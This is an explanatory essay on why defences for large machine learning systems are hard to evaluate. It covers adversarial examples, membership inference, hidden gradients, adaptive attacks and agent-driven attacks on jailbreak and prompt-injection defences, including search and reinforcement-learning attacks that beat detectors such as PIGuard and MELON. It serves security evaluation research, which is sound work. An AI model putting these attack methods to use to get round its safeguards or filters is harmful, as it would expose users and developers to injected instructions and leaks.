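# Why it is hard to know whether a defence for a large machine learning system works

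## What it means to trust a defence

In machine learning, a program called a model adjusts its internal numbers to fit a large body of examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules written by a programmer. The largest models, including the language models behind chatbots, learn from text and images gathered across the internet. Companies build them into search engines, coding tools and assistants that browse the web or send email for a user. These systems attract adversaries, who may want to recover private records from the training data, plant false data, fool the model with a crafted input, or alter the model itself. A defence is any measure meant to prevent such attacks.

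The study of such attacks and defences is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject published between 2021 and July 2024. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, found that other researchers had quickly defeated most defences against inputs crafted to make a model err. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models have made the problems harder to define, solve and measure. Few defences come with a mathematical proof, and Vassilev and colleagues note that developers adopt many of them because they appear to work in practice. A decision to trust a defence therefore usually depends on how far its test results can be trusted.

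### The system as a pipeline

A developer first collects data, which for a language model means copying text from a very wide range of websites that no single organisation controls. The developer then filters the data, for instance by removing duplicates and abnormal items. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across the whole collection and picks up general abilities, some of them unwanted. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of example answers and human ratings, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

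The finished model rarely runs alone. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes the components that usually surround it: a preprocessor that prepares inputs, an output filter that blocks certain answers, and a query filter that rejects requests resembling an attack. Many systems also give the model documents fetched while it runs, or connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line.

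Security researchers have mapped attacks onto this pipeline for at least a decade. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) described adversaries who manipulate data collection, corrupt the model or tamper with its outputs. Poisoning, which means altering training data to change how the trained model behaves, happens at the start of the pipeline. Publishers of large datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses, so an adversary who buys one of the listed domains can change what others download from it. Fine-tuning data is also exposed because many people contribute to it. A company that starts from someone else's pretrained model inherits whatever that supplier put into it, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off).

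Malicious inputs arrive once the system is running. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce content that the developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read on the user's behalf. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to a design in which a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The model can therefore follow instructions in text that it should treat only as data.

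Tampering requires the ability to change the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Anyone who can download the model can change them, and a customer whom the developer allows to fine-tune a hosted model can do so to a degree. Either can retrain the model until it no longer refuses.

Privacy leakage begins when a model memorises particular records during training. Those records later leak through the model's answers or the components around it. One kind of attack can also make another more effective. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how adversaries might cooperate, describes poisoned records that push a model to memorise more, which makes private records easier to detect. A privacy defence that holds against an adversary who only queries the model may therefore fail when someone else has tampered with the training data.

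### Threat models

A threat model specifies the goal, knowledge, access and resources of the adversary a defence is meant to withstand. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues treat it as part of the defence. They point out that without a threat model, a claim of security is either unfalsifiable or trivially false, since an adversary with no limits could rewrite the model.

Whether an output filter works as a defence depends on the adversary's goal. Suppose the filter blocks any answer that copies a passage of the training data word for word. It stops an adversary who wants the system to print such a passage. But a second adversary, who already has a text and wants to know whether the developer trained on it, can find out by checking whether the filter blocks it, because the filter lets other passages through. Debenedetti and colleagues used this method to detect training data with near-perfect accuracy,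 and to find the exact date at which the training data of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, ended. They also recovered private cryptographic keys from the training set of a public language model. The attack works even for keys that the model had not memorised, so the filter exposed secrets that the model would not have revealed without it.

Assumptions about the adversary's knowledge need as much care as assumptions about the goal. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, security engineers assume that the adversary knows how the defence works and lacks at most a small secret, such as a key. That secret should be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. Debenedetti and colleagues assumed that the adversary knows which filters a system uses, both because of this principle and because developers tend to pick from a handful of standard implementations.

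A white-box adversary has full knowledge of the model and its parameters, while a black-box adversary can only send queries and read the results. A defence that withstands a white-box adversary also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse is not necessarily true. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defence should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and adjusted to defeat it.

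### Membership inference and its two error rates

The filter example depended on membership inference, which means deciding from a trained model whether a given record was in its training data. This can do harm by itself, since a person's presence in a dataset of patients with some disease reveals that they have it. It is also the simplest privacy attack to measure. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data (a member) or a fresh record from the same source (a non-member). The adversary sees the record, queries the model and guesses whether the record is a member.

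In practice the adversary computes a score for each record and guesses "member" whenever the score passes a threshold. Here are ten invented guesses with the threshold at 0.5.

| Record | In the training data? | Score | Guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.97 | Member | True positive |
| 2 | Yes | 0.81 | Member | True positive |
| 3 | No | 0.74 | Member | False positive |
| 4 | Yes | 0.62 | Member | True positive |
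| 5 | No | 0.45 | Non-member | Correct |
| 6 | Yes | 0.41 | Non-member | Missed |
| 7 | No | 0.33 | Non-member | Correct |
| 8 | Yes | 0.30 | Non-member | Missed |
| 9 | No | 0.18 | Non-member | Correct |
| 10 | No | 0.06 | Non-member | Correct |

The true positive rate is the share of members that the adversary correctly calls members, here three of five, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the adversary wrongly calls members, here one of five, or 20%. Seven of the ten guesses are right. If the adversary raises the threshold to 0.8, it calls only records 1 and 2 members. The true positive rate falls to 40% and the false positive rate to zero. Each threshold gives a pair of rates, so a single attack has a curve of them.

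False positives matter more than they may seem to, because outside the game most records an adversary might ask about are non-members. If 100 of 10,000 candidate records are members, an adversary with the rates in the table names 60 members correctly and 1,980 non-members wrongly, so its accusations are right about 3% of the time. An adversary with a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 0.1% names 40 members and about 10 non-members, so its accusations are right about 80% of the time. The second adversary is therefore far more dangerous to the members it finds, although it finds fewer of them.

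### Average case and worst case

A single accuracy figure hides this difference. Carlini, Chien and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. The second is right with probability 50.05% on every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, because the first is right about all of the 0.1% and, on average, half of the other 99.9%. Yet the first exposes one user in a thousand and the second is useless to an attacker.

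The same thing happens with real attacks. The researchers trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs, kept another 25,000 aside as non-members, and ran a simple attack that labels an image a member when the model's error on it is low. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. On the 1% of images with the lowest error, where membership should have been most certain, it was right only 48% of the time. On the 1% with the highest error, it was right every time. The attack could therefore identify non-members with confidence, but not members. At a false positive rate of only 0.1%, its true positive rate was zero.

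They therefore recommended judging an attack by its true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, and *LeakBoost* (2026), which proposes a new membership attack, still follows that convention. Many papers also report the area under the curve of the two rates, which equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guesswork, 1 for a perfect attack, and 0.76 for the ten records above. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran one of the strongest known attacks against language models of up to a billion parameters and found areas below 0.7 in practical settings. This is fairly reassuring about the typical record, but a few records could still be badly exposed, because an attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses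 on the rest has an area barely above 0.5.

Average and worst-case performance differ just as much when the danger is a bad output. Suppose a tester draws 300 inputs at random from ordinary use and the system handles all of them properly. If the system failed on 1% of such inputs, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a good approximation of this bound, so 3,000 clean tests would lower it to about 0.1%.

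This bound holds for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, but does not cover inputs that an adversary chooses. Running more tests does not fix this. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion, and note that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. Such a system is practically perfect for ordinary users, but an adversary who works out which input causes the failure can send that input every time.

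Average-case reliability is the expected loss over inputs drawn from some distribution, where the loss measures how badly the system behaves. Worst-case robustness is the average, over inputs, of the largest loss the adversary can cause on each one by any change the threat model allows. A tester can estimate average-case reliability from a few hundred samples, but measuring worst-case robustness requires a search over all the allowed changes, which is usually too large to carry out exactly. Rando and colleagues think that language models may have improved on the average measure but have barely improved on the worst-case one.

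However, real adversaries have limited budgets, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that testing and patching can make an attack too difficult for many would-be attackers. This is a sensible aim, as long as the developer claims only that the system is harder to attack, not that it is immune.

### Bounds from below and from above

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, meaning that a defender has to show that no attack succeeds. One successful attack inside the threat model refutes a claim of robustness, however many attacks failed before it, but a failed attack supports the claim only to the extent that it would have succeeded against a weak defence.

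The image classifier above illustrates the second half of this. An evaluator who ran only the simple attack, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, would have found no leakage. Carlini, Chien and colleagues then built a stronger attack, which compares the model's error on a record with the errors of other models trained with and without that record. At low false positive rates, it succeeded about ten times as often as earlier attacks. The classifier was equally private under both tests. The researchers concluded that training methods with a reputation for privacy might owe it to the weakness of past attacks.

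An attack, then, measures harm from below: the true worst case is at least as bad as what the attack achieved. A proof works from the other side and limits the harm that any attack within its assumptions could do. For a single input the relation is

*loss that an attack achieved ≤ worst loss within the threat model ≤ loss that a proof allows*

The middle quantity is the one that people want to know, and usually nobody can compute it. In privacy the upper bound most often comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's output, and the lower bound from a privacy audit, an experiment that attacks the training procedure. Imagine a proof that no adversary can exceed a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and an audit whose best attack reaches 0.4%. The real exposure lies somewhere between 0.4% and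 5%. A better attack would raise the lower figure and a tighter proof would reduce the upper one. (An audit also rests on a finite number of trials, so its lower bound carries a confidence level, like the 300 tests.)

For most defences of language models, only a lower bound on the worst case is known. Without a proof, failed attacks set no upper bound, so the evaluator has to argue from the quality of the attacks.

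### Three questions for any claim

When a developer says that a defence works, a reader can ask exactly what the developer promises, what the evidence shows, and whether the deployed version is the one that was tested.

Whether an attack breaks a defence depends on exactly what was promised. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of a defence meant to withstand any change to an image with an L2 norm of up to 1.5. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change across all pixel values. Suppose an attacker fools the model by changing every value by a little under 0.1, which keeps the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value, below 0.1. On a small colour image with 3,072 values, this change has an L2 norm of about 5.5, far outside the promise. The attack shows that the defence may be of limited use, but does not break it. With language models, a reader often cannot tell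 whether an attack has broken the defence, because the promise is that the model will not produce harmful content whatever the input, and neither "harmful" nor "whatever the input" has a precise boundary.

The strength of the evidence for a defence depends on who attacked the system, what they knew, how long they tried, and whether the reported number is an average. Vassilev and colleagues want people who propose a defence to try hard to break it themselves, but they acknowledge that this work is slow and often not done. They also warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that someone with more time, money or luck would find.

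The last question is easy to forget, since a test report and a product may have the same name. Rando and colleagues note that companies update many hosted models without announcement, so outside researchers cannot tell which version they tested or whether a result still holds. A developer may also test the model alone and then deploy it behind filters, which can add new leaks, as the copying filter did. Developers often quantise a model, storing its parameters at lower numerical precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The rounding can weaken the model's resistance to attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which an adversary exploits this step, so that the full-precision model appears harmless when inspected but the quantised copy that users run is harmful.

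## Why surviving known attacks proves little

Papers that propose a defence usually list attacks that failed against it. Concluding from this list that the defence is "robust" requires three premises, which few papers state.

1. The evaluators ran a set of known attacks, and almost none succeeded.
2. They ran the attacks properly, so the same attacks would have beaten a weak defence.
3. No other attack within the threat model would do much better.

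If all three hold, the defence is robust within its threat model. The first is a matter of record and usually true. The second is sometimes false, but an evaluator can check it, for instance by running the same attacks on an undefended model. The third is usually false, and the list of failed attacks does little to support it. Researchers developed the known attacks to beat earlier systems. Whoever designs a new defence has read about those attacks and can keep adjusting the design until they stop working. By the time the paper appears, the known attacks are a biased sample, made up largely of the ones the designer knew how to stop. A real adversary comes later and can try other attacks.

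*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) compares a final adaptive attack to the fresh data developers use to test a finished model. By that comparison, a static test set (a fixed collection of known attacks reused against each new defence) resembles data the model has already seen in training.

### How a defence can hide its gradient

Much of the evidence against the third premise comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The standard way to find one uses the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attacker moves each pixel a small step in the harmful direction,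 pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the threat model allows, and computes the gradient again:

*next image = clip(current image + step size × sign of the gradient)*

Researchers call this projected gradient descent, and they repeat the step hundreds or thousands of times. A common limit on the change is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 levels a pixel can take.

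The procedure needs a useful gradient, and a defence can spoil the gradient without fixing the weakness. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues studied, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attacker cannot tell which way to change the pixel. Images that fool the classifier still exist within the limit, but gradient descent no longer finds them.

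The designers' own attack on this encoding left the classifier with 50% accuracy at the 0.031 limit. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unchanged to get its output, but computed the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly rather than in steps. This reduced accuracy to zero. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to label them correctly. They reported 80% accuracy under attack for the combination, but the new attack cut this to 30%. That is lower than the accuracy with adversarial training alone, because the combined model had been trained against an attack too weak to find its errors.

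Randomness can also hide a gradient. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw could mislead an attacker on the next. Its designers dismissed an attack over many more draws as computationally impossible, and reported 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack they ran. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws and reduced accuracy to zero. Other defences pass the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use.

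The researchers examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. The designers claimed that all nine could withstand white-box attackers, but gave no proofs. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, each time within the threat model of the original paper. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below what their designers had claimed. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy at the 0.031 limit, on a set of images where an ordinary classifier gets about 95% right without an attack.

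Test results often show signs of a hidden gradient. White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box attacks, since the attacker knows more, and many small steps should do better than one large one. Attacks should succeed more often when they can make larger changes to the input, and should always succeed when there is no limit on the change. If the results break any of these rules, the attack is probably malfunctioning. The thermometer results broke the first rule, because the designers' white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while a black-box attack using adversarial examples made for a different model reduced it to 67%.

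### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

Designers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them, although almost all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

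Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't show how often defences fail across the whole field. But they chose the defences before attacking any of them, and they reported on every one. In most cases, their attacks reduced accuracy to that of a model with no defence.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) broke thirteen defences without new techniques, using attacks that were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had used. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Some had set the attack to maximise a badly chosen loss function, so even a perfect search could end on an image that the classifier still labelled correctly. An adaptive attack can therefore fail because the designer put in too little effort or lacked insight, and a designer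 who wants the defence to work has little reason to keep trying once the attacks stop succeeding.

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which reviews the record, still counts it as robust in practice. However, it works less well as models grow, protects only against the kind of change used in training, and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The paper also concludes that no current defence is satisfactory on all three of scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

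### What the 2019 guidelines ask for

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidelines to catch errors of this kind. They want designers to attack their own finished defences, and to ask why existing attacks might fail and how to change those attacks. Running published attacks at their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those settings against other defences.

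Much of their checklist concerns the second premise, that the attacks worked properly. An evaluator should double the number of steps in an attack and check that its success rate does not rise. The same attack should beat a similar model without the defence, and a newly invented attack should beat a model broken on purpose. The evaluator should also try attacks that use no gradient, and some that the designer did not use in training, since a model can learn to resist one attack but no others.

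Evaluators can also overestimate a defence by reporting only the strongest single attack. Suppose one attack fools 30 of 100 images and a second fools a different 30. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 70%, but an adversary can use whichever attack works on each image, which fools 60 images and leaves accuracy at 40%. The guidelines therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image across all attacks and averaging those results, instead of reporting the average for the best single attack.

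They also ask for accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a defence that rejects every input cannot be fooled but is useless. Finally, they ask designers to release their code and trained models. When Athalye and colleagues examined the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn against treating the list as a test to pass. A worthless defence could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, which they regard as one of the strongest defences, does not satisfy them all.

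### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who moved on to language models largely dropped these habits. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that designers tested their defences on old collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, or with general-purpose search programs given little computing power. The paper judges this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of defences for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), also found that most tests were static.

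Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences of four types.

- Three defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction that a program has optimised to block jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen what goes into or comes out of the model.
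- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a secret. Data Sentinel checks whether suspicious text stops a model from repeating a hidden key. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a dummy request, and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions as before.

The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient-based attacks adapt the method used on images to text. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by trial and error, rewarding attempts that come closer to the goal. In the search attack, one language model proposes variations on earlier attempts, another grades how close each came, and the better ones are used in the next round. The fourth kind came from people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

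They distinguished white-box access from two kinds of black-box access: one where the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and one where the attacker sees only the finished text. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work and followed the original paper's test procedure where they could, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences.

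Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while search-based attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on a static test to 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a task other than the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Search-based attacks beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge.

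The researchers tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, a simulated office where an assistant handles messages, travel and files. For seven of the eight, the table shows the share of 80 attack scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, first with AgentDojo's fixed attack and then with search. It also shows the median number of queries before the first success and the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed.

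| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 0% | 49% |
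| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 0% | 71% |

(For Protect AI, the researchers left out some scenarios that the attacker could not have completed.)

The static column for GPT-5 Mini is zero in every row, including the first, where there is no defence. A designer who added any of these defences to that model and ran the static test would record a perfect score but learn nothing about whether the defence works, because the model already had a perfect score without it. Search found successful attacks on the undefended model in three of the four scenarios.

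The 1% quoted for the prompt defences has a similar explanation. It matches the result for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely changed the static rate.

The table also shows where the attacks were weaker. PIGuard limited the search attack to a 71% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than the other models, and several defences lowered the success rate from its baseline of 75%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this. They also left out systems that fix a plan before reading any untrusted text, which can do fewer kinds of task, because an injection is certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is therefore strong evidence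 against the twelve original evaluations, but weaker evidence about defences in general.

### Why people still beat programs at text

A program that needs little compute can find attacks on image models far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues regard this as the exception in computer security, where people find most new attacks with help from programs. The program works well on images because pixel values vary almost continuously. A small change to the image therefore changes the loss by a small, fairly predictable amount, and the program can build an attack from thousands of these changes.

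Gradients are an unreliable guide for attacks on text, because an attacker has to replace one word or word fragment with another, and a slight rewording can change the model's behaviour in ways the gradient does not predict. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune an addition of only 20 word fragments. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack on only one of the twelve defences and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

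A search for attacks also needs feedback on which failed attempts came closer to working. If the only feedback is whether the attack worked, a search that has not yet succeeded is no better than random guessing. The researchers therefore had a language model grade failed attempts. But a program can learn to get high grades without achieving the goal, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

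People can succeed with less feedback than search uses. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while search succeeded in 69%. The human competitors did not know whether they faced a defence, or which one. As a group, they also used queries more efficiently.

The comparison somewhat favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. Three competitors attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. A few testers hired by a developer may therefore do no better than a program. The competition was probably strong because of the number and variety of people in it.

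The competition also shows how an average can hide the worst case. Only two or three submissions in a thousand succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, but a single success is enough for an attacker.

### AI agents as attackers

If adaptive testing depends on skilled people, few designers will be able to do much of it. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they tested. Their argument applies to any fixed attack program, but it applies less to an AI agent that reads the code of a defence and writes a new attack for it.

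*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break defences. It includes 51 implementations of image defences from published research and 24 exercises from a self-study course, where the defences were rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return the images altered within a set limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal level. In the paper's final version, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the research defences. The best single model it names, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the research defences. Newer models probably do better.

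In the first version of the study, running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a designer might as well run one before publishing. But an agent's failure is poor evidence that a defence works. The strongest agent in that version could put only 31 of the 51 research defences into a form it could attack, obtained usable gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it, a mistake that a person who knew the library would avoid.

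*Claudini* (2026) instead has agents improve the attack algorithm itself. The agent starts with more than 30 published gradient attacks on language models and their scores. It writes a new variant, tests it on a fixed computing budget, reads the result and tries again. One run produced a method that succeeded in every test case against the larger version of Meta-SecAlign (the MetaSecAlign of the previous study), compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. Against a model that screens requests for safety, the agent's best method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

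The agents had few original ideas and made most of their progress by recombining and tuning existing attacks. They did much worse without the library. They had developed the method that beat Meta-SecAlign while working on an unrelated task with other models, so it was a better general attack, with nothing specific to Meta-SecAlign. This suggests that some defences look strong only because nobody has yet spent much time improving the standard attacks.

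*Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. That seems reasonable where the evaluator has the model's parameters, which these attacks require. Agents can also attack through conversation alone, as in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. Attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time with a single message, but 8.3% to 19.0% of the time with 15 rounds, in which they could read each reply and change tactics. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single automated attacker can miss more than half of the attacks that several would find.

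Agents have therefore made it much easier to show that a weak defence is weak. Supporting the third premise is still difficult, because another agent or a person may break a defence that one agent could not.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

A developer might object that real attackers have limited budgets, so a defence that stops many of them is worth having even if a research team could break it in a week. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly argues that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

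Nasr and colleagues accept part of this. They think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, though stacking several did not stop their own attacks. But they argue that making attacks harder is not enough to make a defence secure. Cryptography also relies on attacks being hard, but breaking a well-designed system takes more computation than current technology can supply. A defence that can be broken with a fixed amount of computation on commodity hardware, such as 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors, offers nothing comparable. Athalye and colleagues go further, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes a second.

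Whether to deploy a defence that only increases the computing an attack needs depends on who the attackers are, what they stand to gain, and whether they must repeat the computation for each target. Needing a day's computing may deter someone who wants a single forbidden answer, but it will not deter a criminal who can send the resulting text to thousands of assistants, because the computing needed per victim is then close to zero.

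The objection does not justify relying on static tests, however, because a static test measures what happens when the attacker makes no effort, so it cannot show how much effort success would take. The query counts in the table above are a better guide. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median from 13 to 46 queries (counting only the scenarios in which search succeeded). That is a real increase, but a program can easily send 46 queries.

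A claim about how much effort an attack takes would need to be supported by success rates at several levels of effort. Schneier on Security reproduced figures in July 2026 that partly meet this requirement. Prompt injection succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%. Nobody could have calculated the 20.0% from the 3.1%. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.969 to the power of 15, or about 38%. The measured rate is lower, presumably because some targets are much harder than others and repeated attempts on those mostly fail. For the same reason, nobody can calculate from the 2.0% for Opus 5 how often an attacker with 800 queries would succeed.

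The report would also need the same curve for the undefended model, to show how much the defence added to the effort an attack requires. It should state the attacker's access and count the human time, computing and money spent on developing and running the attack. It should explain whether an attacker could practise on a private copy, where repeated failures would alert nobody, and whether one successful text works on other targets. It should give the loss in ordinary usefulness, which was large for PIGuard. It also needs a date, because later attacks can achieve more with the same resources. Agents raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 82% to 100% without any increase in the computing allowed for each attack.

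## Why attack success is hard to define and score in language models

An evaluator has to decide what counts as a success before reporting a success rate. This is easy for image classifiers. In a typical test, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range (the 0.031 limit described earlier), and the evaluator counts the images that the classifier then labels wrongly. A program can check the pixel limit and the labels by arithmetic, so two teams running the same attack on the same model should get about the same success rate.

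In image classification, limits on how much an attacker may change an image keep the correct answer fixed. If the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer. A chatbot should withhold weapon instructions whatever the user types, so attacks on it have no similar limit. Role-play, long conversations and strings of gibberish are all valid attacks, and in some threat models so is retraining the model. Some attacks succeed only trivially, as when a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the user learns nothing from it. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

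The line between forbidden and allowed outputs is unclear. Researchers usually turn a developer's policy into a list of test requests, and the list may not match the policy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the earlier comparison had reported its highest success rate, over 80%, in this political category.

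Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow. One paper reported that a new method succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for the gradient attack GCG. But it sampled 392 replies to each request for the new method and kept the most promising, and sampled only one for GCG. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, with no jailbreak at all. They sampled 50 replies to each request at a setting that made the replies very random, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, though with a slightly different scoring system.

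### Seven challenges in six research areas

Rando and colleagues think that difficulties like these affect most of the field. In their position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (first posted in February 2025 and published at ICML 2026), they argue that security problems became harder to define, solve and evaluate when researchers moved from classifiers to language models, and that another decade of work may produce little progress.

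The paper breaks this claim into seven challenges and marks which of six research areas face each one. The areas are jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning, membership inference, unlearning (changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain data or knowledge) and "un-finetunable" models, which are meant to stay safe even after an attacker retrains them.

| Challenge | What makes it harder than for image classifiers | Areas marked |
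|---|---|---|
| Defining success | People disagree about whether a reply is harmful | All six |
| Bounding attacks | Any input is allowed, and some attackers can change the model | All except membership inference |
| Delimiting data | Training sets cover much of the internet and contain many near-copies | Poisoning, membership inference, unlearning |
| Searching for attacks | Gradients are a poor guide to changes in text | All except membership inference |
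| Building principled defences | Nobody can prove that a defence meets a goal with no formal definition | All except membership inference |
| Measuring harm and utility | Scoring takes judgement, and the model has no single task | All except membership inference |
| Reproducing results | Companies keep models closed and change them | All except un-finetunable models and unlearning |

The marks record the researchers' opinion and don't show how serious each problem is. For example, prompt injection has a mark for difficulty in defining success, although the paper says the goal of an injection is often clear. If an injection is supposed to make an assistant send an email, a program can check whether the email was sent. Jailbreaks have no such test, so they are harder to score.

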